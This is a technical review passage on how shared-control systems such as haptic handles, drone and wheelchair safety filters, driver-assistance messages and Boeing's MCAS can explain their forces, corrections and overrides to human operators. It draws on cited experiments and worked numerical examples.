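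A weak pull is also ambiguous, because the force is the stiffness multiplied by the distance. A pull of 0.2 newtons could mean the machine's position is 20 millimetres away and its certainty is at the minimum, or that it is less than 3 millimetres away and its certainty is at the maximum. To tell which, the operator has to know the distance from another source, or perhaps wiggle the handle to feel how much the force changes with distance.

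The handle also carries other forces, and the operator feels only the total. A drag of 7.5 newtons for every metre per second resists any movement of the hand, whatever the machine's certainty, so moving at 0.2 metres per second meets 1.5 newtons of resistance. That is as much as the spring at its stiffest exerts at a displacement of 20 millimetres. A second, much stiffer spring pushes the hand away from surfaces, and in the run described above the operator had to overcome it to reach the hole.

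Other designers have varied the stiffness for other reasons. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) tied a lane-keeping system's authority to the time left before the car would cross the line. A change in the wheel's feel therefore indicates urgency, while in Owan and colleagues' handle it indicates certainty. A person who switches from one machine to the other has to relearn what the change means.

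### Force when the software has the last word

Haptic shared control leaves the operator free to push through the force and crash. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, wanted software that could correct the operator's commands and also let the operator feel the corrections. Their program takes the operator's command to a drone, u_h, and calculates the closest command that is safe. It then applies this force to the joystick:

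$$F = K(u_{safe} - u_h)$$

K is a constant. If the operator's command is already safe, the machine's command is equal to it and the force is zero. If the operator accelerates toward a tree, the joystick pushes back in proportion to the correction.

Twelve people flew a simulated drone through a forest of 45 randomly placed trees and photographed four targets. Each person flew four times in each of four conditions, in a balanced order. The researchers told them they might feel forces but didn't explain what the forces meant.

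| Condition | Command the drone follows | Corrective force on the joystick | Crashes in 48 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Operator's | No | 26 |
| Haptic shared control | Operator's | Yes | 8 |
| Shared autonomy | Corrected | No | 0 |
| Haptic shared autonomy | Corrected | Yes | 0 |

The second row is good evidence that people can use a force nobody has explained to them. Participants who felt the correction but could ignore it crashed less than a third as often as they did without help. Enforcing the correction was enough to prevent every crash, but participants' commands were significantly closer to the safe ones when they also felt the force. Average speed did not differ significantly. Participants ranked the version with both correction and force highest on all five questions, including which version they liked best overall and which made them most aware of the drone's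 surroundings.

Zhang, Tron and Khurshid call the closeness of the two commands human-robot agreement, but it may not involve any understanding. The force pushes the hand toward the safe command, so it would increase agreement even if someone held the joystick loosely and thought about something else. The researchers didn't pause the flights to ask participants why the drone had turned or what it would do next. Participants' answers about how well the drone's motion matched their intentions didn't differ significantly between conditions. The evidence on awareness comes mainly from participants' own rankings.

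A force that depends on the operator's command can also cause vibration. The operator reacts to the push by changing the command, which changes the push, and the operator reacts again. The disturbance grows with each round if one extra newton leads the operator to change the command enough to produce another 1.2 newtons, but dies away if the change produces only 0.8. The 2021 experiment did not have this problem, but Zhang and Tron (2024), in *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy*, added a limit on the force to prevent it and tested the result on a real drone.

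Because of the limit, the force reflects the correction less exactly. The limit works like a store of energy that the system can build up and draw on, so the force allowed for a given correction may depend on what happened in the preceding seconds. One of Zhang and Tron's two designs computes the safe command first and then the force. The other computes both together and may produce a different safe command to keep the force down. If an operator asked why a drone using the second design had turned so sharply, part of the true answer might be that the software was keeping the joystick from shaking.

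### When the force arrives late

Distance makes the force harder to interpret, because the machine's command takes time to reach the operator's hand. Suppose the operator and the machine make the same movement at 0.2 metres per second, but the machine's position arrives 0.2 seconds late. At the handle, the machine appears to lag 40 millimetres behind. A spring as stiff as Owan and colleagues' strongest setting would pull the operator back with 3 newtons, which would feel like strong disagreement even though the two movements match.

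Late forces can also feed energy into the loop and make it unstable. One established remedy adds damping to absorb the excess energy. Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Enhancing the Force Transparency of Time Domain Passivity Approach* that this makes the position drift and the force jitter. An operator could easily mistake the jitter for a machine that keeps switching between goals. *Practical Approaches Towards Transparent and Stable Bilateral Teleoperation Under Time-Varying Network Delay* notes that remedies for instability often reduce transparency.

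In these papers, "transparent" has the engineering sense of "unobtrusive." A link perfectly transparent in this sense may reveal nothing about what the software is doing.

*Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Gülecyüz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes its arbitration as "transparency- and confidence-aware", and here too "transparency" evidently refers to the quality of the link. The robot gradually learns a task from an operator who controls it remotely. The software accounts for the operator's reliance on old feedback when it infers their intent. To divide control, it weighs the operator's confidence, which the delay reduces, against its confidence in what the robot has learned. In a test with 12 participants, the method improved how accurately the software inferred intent, how well the task was performed and the quality of what the robot finally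 learned.

These gains don't show that operators could tell what the machine was doing, although better inference should at least mean fewer unwelcome pushes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) also points out that the delay was artificial. That paper tests its own assistance on a live, congested mobile network, where the delay varies and operators can't get used to a constant lag.

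### Should drivers share the wheel?

Researchers have debated the use of force to communicate most in relation to cars. De Winter and colleagues based a paper on a debate that grew out of ten years of lectures. In the paper, Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that continuous force keeps the driver informed and involved. A driver who shares the steering feels what the automation is doing and where it falls short, and can correct it without switching it off, whereas one who only supervises may discover a failure too late. His evidence includes a simulator experiment in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, while all those who had been supervising an automated car went off the road.

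De Winter replies that a total sensor failure at the worst possible moment is very rare, and that the everyday benefit is small. On a narrow road in one simulator study, drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with haptic help and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which could reduce the safety benefit. In the same study, letting the force fade above a threshold speed prevented the speeding.

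He also disputes that the force keeps drivers informed. When the driver happens to follow the machine's path closely, or holds the wheel loosely, the torque may be too weak to feel. The driver then can't tell whether the system is steering the same way or has switched off. Volvo's Pilot Assist uses status lights for this reason. This is probably his most damaging objection to using force as an explanation, because the spring law produces no torque when the driver's steering matches the machine's.

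If the software plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues name such conflicts as a reason drivers reject these systems. De Winter cites a survey of drivers' trust in which lane-keeping assistance scored lower than adaptive cruise control, partly because people found it uncomfortable. Petermeijer answers with a test-track experiment that used the same control software for traded and shared control. The software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while drivers with shared control could correct the path but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control.

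Newer work suggests that designers can remove much of the conflict. In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) varied how much torque the system supplies in advance for an upcoming curve, before the driver strays. In a driving simulator, higher levels of this support reduced the conflict between the two torques by 70 per cent and steering effort by 81 per cent, and drivers accepted the system more readily. These results strongly counter the complaint that the system is annoying, but they raise a problem for Abbink's other argument, because a driver who makes only a fifth of the steering effort may not stay very involved. Petermeijer already warns that drivers could keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

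De Winter's strongest evidence is a calculation based on crash rates from a simulator study of swerving around a pedestrian. He assumes 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 99 per cent of the time and into oncoming traffic otherwise. Traded control, which in that study disconnected the steering wheel, would lead to 10 collisions. Haptic control would lead to 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance, because drivers resist a correct swerve or fail to complete it. Abbink wants to leave such emergency systems out of the comparison, since they act only at the last moment and do what no human could. De Winter calls this a "No true Scotsman" fallacy, which means protecting a claim by ruling out the counterexample. Either way, the result shows that drivers can feel a correct command and still not follow it in time.

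Advocates of shared control and of traded control could both appeal to responsibility. Against traded control, Abbink cites a study in which people blamed the driver, not the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash after a sudden automation failure. He considers it unfair to hold drivers responsible when the design has left them out of the loop. But under shared control, an investigator can't tell from the wheel's angle alone who turned it, and a driver who gave way to a wrong push from the machine took part in the error in a way that a supervisor didn't.

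Petermeijer hypothesizes that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can warn the driver well before handing over control, and that shared control suits moderately complex roads, where failures come without warning. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from simulators, and Abbink, Mulder and Boer conceded in 2011 that there was little experimental evidence about long-term use.

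### The same push for different reasons

At any moment, the torque on a steering wheel has only a size and a direction. The driver feels it sooner than they could take in a sentence, but it doesn't convey the reason for the pull. A pull of 1 Nm to the left may mean that there is a cyclist on the right, in which case the driver should yield. It may also mean that the car is drifting over the right-hand lane marking, and the driver can push through if they mean to change lanes. Or the software may have wrongly inferred that the driver wants to turn left, in which case the driver should resist.

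Torques applied for different reasons can even cancel out. If lane keeping pulls the wheel left with 1 Nm while obstacle avoidance pushes it right with 1 Nm, the driver feels nothing, although the software has computed two corrections to the car's course.

The operator can often see the reason for the force. A driver who feels the pull and sees the cyclist needs no further explanation, and Owan and colleagues' operator had the camera view. Force is least informative when the cause is out of sight, as with a robot arm's joint limit or a wrong inference about the goal. A designer could assign a different vibration to each cause, but operators would have to learn the code and recall it while busy with the task.

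The obvious remedy is to show the reason on a screen or in a headset while the force acts on the hand. Mullen and colleagues combined touch with augmented reality, but their pictures showed possible goals and their wristband applied no force to the controls. Recent work that combines a guiding force with a visible reason is hard to find. Perhaps the closest is *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a remote driving system. One component warns the driver of hazards ahead, and another, on board the vehicle, corrects the driver's delayed commands to keep them safe. The warning gives the driver a likely reason for the correction that follows. But because the two components are separate, the vehicle could swerve for one hazard just after warning the driver about another.

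## Explaining corrections and overrides

Software that checks an operator's commands before carrying them out changes a command only if it fails a test, so every change has a reason. The program that kept Zhang, Tron and Khurshid's simulated drone away from trees works this way, and so do many smart wheelchairs. A correction adjusts the command, for example by slightly reducing the speed, while an override cancels or replaces it.

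Designers use overrides because overrides can make a machine safer and quicker to use. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), people completed a wheelchair route significantly faster with shared control than with a joystick alone. A fully autonomous mode was about as fast as shared control, but it optimized for the shortest route and collided twice.

### Predicting, checking and substituting

In 2018, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, described a wheelchair that puts every joystick command through the same steps. The software projects the chair's path on the assumption that the user keeps the joystick where it is. It compares this path with a map of obstacles from laser scanners. If the path is clear, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If the path meets an obstacle, the software samples other possible commands and sends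 the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = 1.2\,c + 0.9\,e^{-|\omega - \omega_h|} + 0.4\,e^{-|v - v_h|}$$

Here v and ω are the speed and turning rate of the candidate command, and v_h and ω_h are the ones the user asked for. The clearance c, between 0 and 1, measures how much free space the candidate leaves. The substitute command therefore balances staying clear of obstacles with doing roughly what the user wanted.

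Suppose the user drives straight toward a table at 0.5 metres per second. The comparison below scores two candidates, using invented clearance values.

| Candidate command | Clearance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, slowing to 0.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1.77 |
| Left turn at 0.6 radians per second, same speed | 0.9 | 1.97 |
| The same left turn, with a bag on the floor nearby | 0.7 | 1.73 |

When the floor on the left is clear, the chair turns. If somebody leaves a bag there, the chair slows down instead, even though the table and the user's command are the same. The message "Table ahead" would explain why the chair didn't continue straight, but not why it turned in one case and slowed down in the other.

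The projection can also cause overrides that the user doesn't need. If someone approaches a wall at 0.5 metres per second, a two-second projection predicts a collision as soon as the wall is less than a metre away, even if they intend to turn at the last moment.

Software that checks commands in this way is called a safety filter, and filters differ in how abruptly they act. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two kinds in a car racing simulator. The conventional kind acts as late as possible:

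$$u = \begin{cases} u_h & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ u_{safe} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

V(x) is the smallest safety margin the car would reach if the software drove it as safely as possible from its current state x. While V is positive, the driver has full control. When V reaches zero, the software replaces the driver's steering and pedal commands with the safest ones available, whatever the driver was trying to do.

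The smoother kind looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$h(x_{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

where h is a safety margin and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the margin were simply a distance and γ were 0.1, a car 10 metres from the edge of the track could use up at most 1 metre in the next step, and a car 5 metres away only half a metre. The filter therefore begins with small corrections well before the limit. Oh and colleagues' version takes its margin from a neural network that learned by practising in the simulator.

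In a study with 83 drivers, driving with the smooth filter was safer and more satisfying than driving without assistance, and the filter didn't reduce comfort or the drivers' sense of control. Drivers also preferred it to the late filter for satisfaction, comfort and sense of control, and it was at least as safe.

After a smooth correction, the driver may not realise that the filter helped, and may brake just as late for the same corner in a car without one. The learned margin also doesn't explain corrections well. It covers both leaving the track and hitting another car, so you can't tell from a value close to zero which of them is about to happen.

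### What an explanation can draw on

An explanation of an override can include the hazard the software predicted, the limit the command would have broken, the substitute command, and how the operator can regain control. All of these matter to the operator of a robot that Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested on electrical safety switches in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*. The operator wears a headset and moves the robot's arms by moving their own. The robot's tool has to touch the selected switch and keep clear of an identical one beside it. About fifty times a second, a filter checks whether the operator's command would keep the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything except the target. The arm can respond in four ways.

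| What the arm does | Why | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the command | The command is safe | Carry on |
| Takes a slightly different path | The command would break the 5 cm limit | Steer away from the other switch |
| Stops where it is | The software has no safe command ready, or its choice failed a final check | Try another direction |
| Returns to its starting pose | The tool was at the limit and the command still pointed inward | Recalibrate, then tell the robot to resume |

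Without an explanation, the operator could easily mistake the stop for a lost connection and the return for a fault. A full explanation of the return might read: "Your command would have taken the tool to within 3 cm of the next switch. The minimum is 5 cm. The arm is going back to its starting position. Recalibrate and confirm to continue." That takes nearly 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so the designer must decide what to leave out. Describing the hazard lets the operator judge whether the override was justified, and giving the limit helps them avoid another one. If they only want to finish the job, the instruction to recalibrate and confirm is probably enough.

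The robot's headset panel shows the live camera picture, the selected target, the gap between the tool and the nearest forbidden object, and the state of the filter. The gap is useful because the operator can watch it shrink before anything happens. But the software measures it against a model of the scene that it builds once, before the arm moves, so the measurement doesn't include anything that arrives later, such as a colleague's hand.

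In 12 rounds with the real robot, the operator reported ten successful operations, and the robot never operated the wrong switch. In a simulated push-button task, the filter led to safe completion in all nine trials, compared with five of nine without it. These results support the filter but don't show how much the panel contributed.

Another option is to show the operator the limit. In *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications*, Zolotas, Wonsick and colleagues (2021) had people tighten bolts with a screwdriver on a remote robot arm. Their virtual-reality headsets showed a solid shape around the tool, representing all the movements the arm could safely make at that moment. Operators could see from the shape that a movement would fail before they tried it. The software calculates the shape from joint limits and obstacles. For instance, no point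 on the arm may move toward an obstacle by more than the distance between them.

The shape shows where the limit is but not what causes it. The software also shrinks the shape as the arm nears the bolt inferred to be the goal, to guide the operator there. An operator who reaches the edge therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether the arm has run out of reach, come close to an obstacle or started to home in on the wrong bolt. The experiment supported using these shapes to assist the operator, but the researchers concluded that getting their full benefit as visual guides would take longer studies.

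### A wheelchair that displays its corrections

In *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) coined the term Explainable Shared Control for designing the assistance and the information about it together. They argue that people get frustrated when a command doesn't produce the response they expected, because their idea of the robot no longer matches how it works. A headset that reveals the robot's inner workings should help them correct that idea.

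The 2018 wheelchair trial was an early test of this approach. Its HoloLens headset could show four cues:

- a grey path on the floor, where the user's own command would take the chair in the next two seconds
- green circles where that path met an obstacle
- a green arrow for the joystick command and a red arrow for the command that went to the motors
- a rear-view picture from a camera behind the seat

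The path and the circles show the predicted hazard, and the red arrow shows the substitute command. No cue shows the user how to regain control, but the user hardly needs one, since the chair responds to the joystick again as soon as the projected path is clear.

Sixteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 31 drove a route four times. The route included a narrow corridor, several turns, a doorway and a section driven in reverse. Everyone wore the headset, but only one group saw the cues. The researchers told that group what the cues meant but not how to use them, and turned the cues off for the fourth drive to see whether people had come to depend on them.

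The group without cues was faster in every round. It was faster even in the fourth, when neither group had cues, so the groups may have differed in skill. The group with cues improved more relative to its first attempt, but it also had more room to improve. The trial gives no evidence that the cues helped people drive the route faster.

The study gives some idea of why. Many participants misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they were supposed to make the green one match the red one. The colours probably added to the confusion, because red normally means danger or stop, but here it marked the command that the software had judged safe. Participants rarely noticed the cues on the floor, because the headset could only draw in a small area in the middle of their view. The group with cues faced the green circles about a third of the time, while the other group faced the places where the circles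 would have appeared more than three quarters of the time. The rear-view picture and the arrows therefore seem to have drawn people's attention away from the floor.

Participants rated the rear-view picture 4.1 out of 5, the arrows 3.1, and the path and circles 2.4 each. People with the picture also turned their heads significantly less while reversing, which would help users who can't easily move their necks. The most popular cue showed the most about the room, although it also included the path and obstacle markers. Zolotas and colleagues concluded that cues should be easy to see and convey something more meaningful than a raw motor command.

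In the later study, which added eye tracking to the headset, people recovered faster from adverse events caused by the chair not behaving as they expected. Recovery time is a better test of an explanation than total time, because total time includes parts of the route where the software doesn't intervene and the driver needs no explanation. However, people can recover quickly without knowing why the chair intervened, for example by learning to back away whenever a green circle appears.

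### The wheelchair's model of its user

The robot can also be wrong about the user. Zolotas's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, draws much the same distinction as Alonso and de la Puente between what a robot reveals about itself and what it knows about the person. The headset makes the robot transparent to the user, and intent inference does the reverse. *Transparent Intent for Explainable Shared Control in Assistive Robotics* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020) treats both as parts of one problem, since good assistance depends on the user and the robot each having an accurate model of the other.

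In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) developed a method for inferring drivers' intentions using recordings of eight experienced, able-bodied people driving a robotic wheelchair on three routes. They cut the joystick commands and laser readings into nearly 9,000 two-second pieces, which a neural network sorted into 13 groups without labels for what the driver was doing. Some groups matched recognisable manoeuvres, such as reversing or turning on the spot.

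On a route that was not in the training data, a simple classifier using the network's output identified the manoeuvre correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a network trained directly on labelled examples. An automatic rule assigned the labels based on the chair's movement and surroundings, so a correct answer meant recognising a manoeuvre, such as a left turn in a narrow space, rather than the driver's destination.

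The researchers then calculated how often shared control would have intervened if it had been switched on. They counted every intervention as a mistake because none of the drivers had hit anything. A projection that assumed constant velocity, much like the one in the 2018 chair, led to significantly more mistakes than the new network on all three routes. An older type of neural network led to significantly more mistakes than the new one on only one route.

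Better inference reduces the number of overrides that need explaining. It may also provide a reason when the chair doesn't help. If the network can't distinguish turning on the spot from turning while moving forward, the chair could report that. Zolotas and Demiris suggest this use but did not test it, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet asked users whether the groups made sense to them.

### What a braking car should announce

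The best-known experiment on how to word such explanations is a driving simulator study, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). The 64 student participants drove as usual, but the car braked by itself when, for example, debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. About a second before the car braked, three groups each heard a different recorded message, and a fourth group heard nothing.

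| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| "Car is braking" | What the car is doing |
| "Obstacle ahead" | Why |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | Both |

Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both the action and the reason. Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. But those who heard both felt the most anxious and annoyed, and those who heard only the reason felt best. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason in critical situations and only the reason in others.

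They attribute the poor driving to the message "Car is braking", which suggests that the car is in charge and so makes the driver passive. If they are right, a message about the brakes made people less careful with the steering, which the automation never touched. They suggest that the full message caused anxiety because drivers had too much to process at once. Timing may have contributed too. At 150 words a minute, the full message lasts nearly three seconds and "obstacle" is the sixth word, so the car would already have been braking for more than a second when the driver heard the reason.

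The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only one differed between the groups. The p-value for that difference, the probability of seeing one at least as large by chance, works out at about 0.011. A common correction for testing six measures would require a p-value below about 0.008. The scores for feelings are also hard to interpret. Koo and colleagues state that higher scores mean better feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling worst scored 15.57 and the group they describe as feeling best scored 11.75. The researchers probably never reversed the scale as they had planned.

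The simulator also braked only for real hazards, so the experiment couldn't measure whether giving a reason helps drivers recognize false alarms. That may be the most valuable benefit of giving one. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" and sees an empty road has good grounds to suspect a false alarm, which "Car is braking" would not provide.

Later work supports speaking early more than it supports any particular wording. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased people's trust in a self-driving car only if the car gave them before it acted, according to the DBusiness report *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". This finding concerns passengers' trust, whereas Koo and colleagues' main result concerned how people drove.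 A direct replication of the road-edge result would be more useful than either finding, but there doesn't appear to be one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not tell the first 737 MAX pilots about a system called MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. An explanation in the cockpit would have addressed only some of the failures described in the official investigations, although the accidents are often cited to show the need for explanation.

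MCAS responded to the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) and did not test the pilots' commands, so it wasn't a safety filter. When this angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

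Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was reading about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS used only that sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively.

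MCAS issued the unwanted commands because it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. No message to the crew could have corrected the sensor or the design. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each high reading.

Pilots also lacked information about MCAS before the flight. The Indonesian report lists its absence from manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the crash. In recommendations from September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board added that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and deal with an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off, such as the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. Pilots were also used to earlier 737s, where pulling back on the column stops the electric trim from pushing the nose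 down, but doing so did not stop MCAS.

During the flight, the crew could tell that the stabiliser was moving, because large trim wheels beside their knees turned with it, but they had no indication of why. An alert that should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, including this aircraft, because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

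Even a truthful reason might have misled the crew. The message "Nose down: angle of attack too high" would have described exactly why MCAS acted but encouraged them to believe the aircraft was about to stall. "Nose-down trim active, left sensor 21 degrees above right" would have given them grounds to doubt the command.

The day before the crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. With the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they turned off the electric trim with its cutout switches and completed the flight. They didn't know about MCAS either, so a crew could survive without knowing why the fault occurred if they found a way to regain control. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had told airlines to use the cutout switches in this situation, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them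 to turn the trim wheel by hand, and an explanation would not have changed that. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

### When control changes hands

Some overrides last long enough to effectively change who is in charge. If the system doesn't announce the change, people have to infer it from the robot's motion. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot that explored by itself, and explained afterwards why they had intervened. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. An experienced participant gave the robot time to recover before intervening. Neither approach would work well with the switching robot, whose arm may stop because the filter is working as intended. A novice would take this as a sign to push harder, and someone more patient might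 wait indefinitely even though the robot needed them to act.

A message at a change of control has to answer several of the operator's usual questions at once. The table shows how it could do this for the switching robot and for a hypothetical car whose steering assistance is about to switch off.

| What the message must contain | Switching robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Who now controls what | Software controls the arm | You steer, the car keeps its speed |
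| Why control changed | Tool reached the 5 cm limit | Lane markings are missing |
| What the machine will do next | Return to the start and wait | Stop steering in 8 seconds |
| What the operator has to do | Recalibrate and confirm | Take the wheel |

The first row is easy to get wrong when only part of the control is transferred. If Koo and colleagues are right about their drivers, "Car is braking" failed because it did not mention the steering, and "Braking, keep steering" might have worked better in the same number of words. The car in the table also has to give its message before the change, while the switching robot can finish explaining afterwards because its arm stays still until the operator is ready.

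Returning control to the operator can be risky, because their last command may no longer suit the situation. Suppose a wheelchair slows to a crawl behind a pedestrian, and its user pushes the joystick all the way forward. When the pedestrian steps aside, the projected path is clear, so the filter allows the command and the chair may lurch forward. Liu and colleagues designed their robot so that an unchanged command can't restart a movement that the filter has stopped. Recalibrating and confirming takes time, which would be intolerable in a wheelchair that overrides its user every few metres. A chair could instead require the user to let the joystick return to the centre for a moment, but they would need an explanation, or they would think the chair had broken down.

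## Deriving a true reason from the arbitration rule

When a safety filter corrects a command, the reason is the test that the command failed. Linear blending has no such test. A faithful explanation states the factors that actually produced a motion, so for a blended motion it has to account for the blending weight as well as the machine's command.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without describing the computation behind the output. Nobody can observe a language model's decisions directly, so researchers judge the faithfulness of explanations by indirect tests. Arbitration by a formula is much easier to explain faithfully, because the software has both commands and the weight in memory, and anyone with the log can check a statement about how it combined them. It is harder to check why the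 machine issued its own command, especially if a neural network produced it.

### Weight and disagreement

Subtracting the operator's command from both sides of the blending formula gives

$$u - u_h = \alpha u_r + (1-\alpha)u_h - u_h = \alpha\,(u_r - u_h)$$

The left-hand side is the departure, the difference between what the operator commanded and what the machine carries out. It equals the machine's weight times the disagreement between the operator's command and the machine's own.

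Suppose a pilot steers a drone straight ahead and it drifts left at 0.4 metres per second. At least two combinations of weight and disagreement produce that drift.

| | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blending weight α | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Machine's sideways command | 1.0 m/s left | 0.5 m/s left |
| Departure | 0.4 m/s left | 0.4 m/s left |
| Sideways command needed to stop the drift | 0.67 m/s right | 2.0 m/s right |

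In the first case the machine commanded a hard swerve but had less than half of the control. The pilot mainly needs to know what the swerve was for, since there may be a branch ahead that they haven't seen. In the second case the machine commanded a milder correction, but the drift is just as large because the machine has 80 per cent of the control. The pilot also needs to know why it took that much, and that stopping the drift now takes a push three times as strong as in the first case. If the drone can't fly sideways at 2 metres per second, the pilot can't stop the drift with the stick at all.

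The command and the weight are a lot to explain during a flight, but the formula can help a designer choose between them. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the disagreement stays at 0.5, the departure grows from 0.1 to 0.4 entirely because of the weight, so the message should explain the change in weight. If the disagreement grows while the weight stays the same, the message should explain the machine's new command.

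The formula also limits what the blend can explain. With a single weight for all directions, the blended command always departs from the operator's command toward the machine's. If the logged values give a leftward drift of 0.4 but the drone moves left at 0.6, the remaining 0.2 came from something else, such as wind, and a message attributing the whole drift to the assistance would be false.

### Replaying the scene without one of the parties

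The operator often wants to know what would have happened otherwise. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, 2022) proposes answering questions like "Why did P happen rather than Q?" for people who search an area with a drone. When the drone finds something that changes the person's recommended route, an augmented reality headset would alternate between the old and new maps of likely targets while a voice described the change. The researchers built a prototype but did not test it. They would give these explanations only when the route changes, because people who hear too many stop responding to them.

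Under linear blending, the software can get a similar answer by replaying the scene with different weights. The replay follows only the operator's commands at α = 0 and only the machine's at α = 1. Suppose an operator is steering a robot arm toward a cup with a bowl in the way, and the arm swerves. The replay at α = 0 ends with the gripper hitting the bowl, the collision that the assistance prevented. The replay at α = 1 goes around the bowl and continues to the machine's goal. If it ends at a bottle instead of the cup, the operator learns that the software also had the wrong goal.

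Replaying a single step of the control loop gives an exact answer. A longer replay requires an assumption about how the operator would have responded. The simplest is that they would have pushed the joystick exactly as they did, but this is often wrong. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) point out that introducing arbitration inevitably changes how the person behaves. They were discussing training an arbitration rule on recorded data, but the point applies equally to replaying the data.

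The replay at α = 0 doesn't account for the operator's ability to see the bowl and steer around it. At 0.2 metres per second, a gripper 30 centimetres from the bowl takes 1.5 seconds to reach it, which gives the operator plenty of time to react. From 5 centimetres away it takes 0.25 seconds, so a collision is very likely. "You would have hit the bowl" is therefore a fair claim at 5 centimetres but speculation at 30, while "On that course, the gripper would have hit the bowl" is true at both distances.

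The replay at α = 1 has a less obvious problem if the software infers goals. The recorded pushes still affect its estimate of the goal, even though some of them were responses to motion that the replay has changed. Without the original pull to the right, an operator who pushed left to resist it may seem to have wanted an object on the left. A model of how the operator reacts would help with both problems, but the explanation would then depend on that model.

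### Trautman's argument against better interfaces

Some motions have no good explanation, however well the software replays and describes them. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman argues that an interface can explain only as well as its underlying logic allows, "no matter how beautiful the visualization or how realistic the voice".

In his example, an obstacle lies straight ahead and both ways around it are safe. The operator wants to go left, but the machine would go right because that route is slightly safer and more efficient. Suppose the machine is a wheelchair moving forward at 0.5 metres per second towards a pillar 2 metres away. It must shift half a metre sideways to clear the pillar. The operator commands 0.3 metres per second to the left and the machine 0.3 to the right. Either command alone would move the chair 1.2 metres sideways in the four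 seconds before it reaches the pillar. With α = 0.5, the sideways parts cancel and the chair drives straight into the pillar. It also hits the pillar at every other fixed weight between about 0.3 and 0.7.

Neither the operator's reasons nor the machine's explain this motion. "Passing on the right because the gap is wider" is a true account of the machine's command, but the chair isn't passing on the right. The departure formula correctly gives a shift of 0.3 metres per second to the right of the operator's command, but nobody intended the resulting motion. The software could truthfully report that the two commands had cancelled out, but that describes the failure without giving a reason to drive at a pillar.

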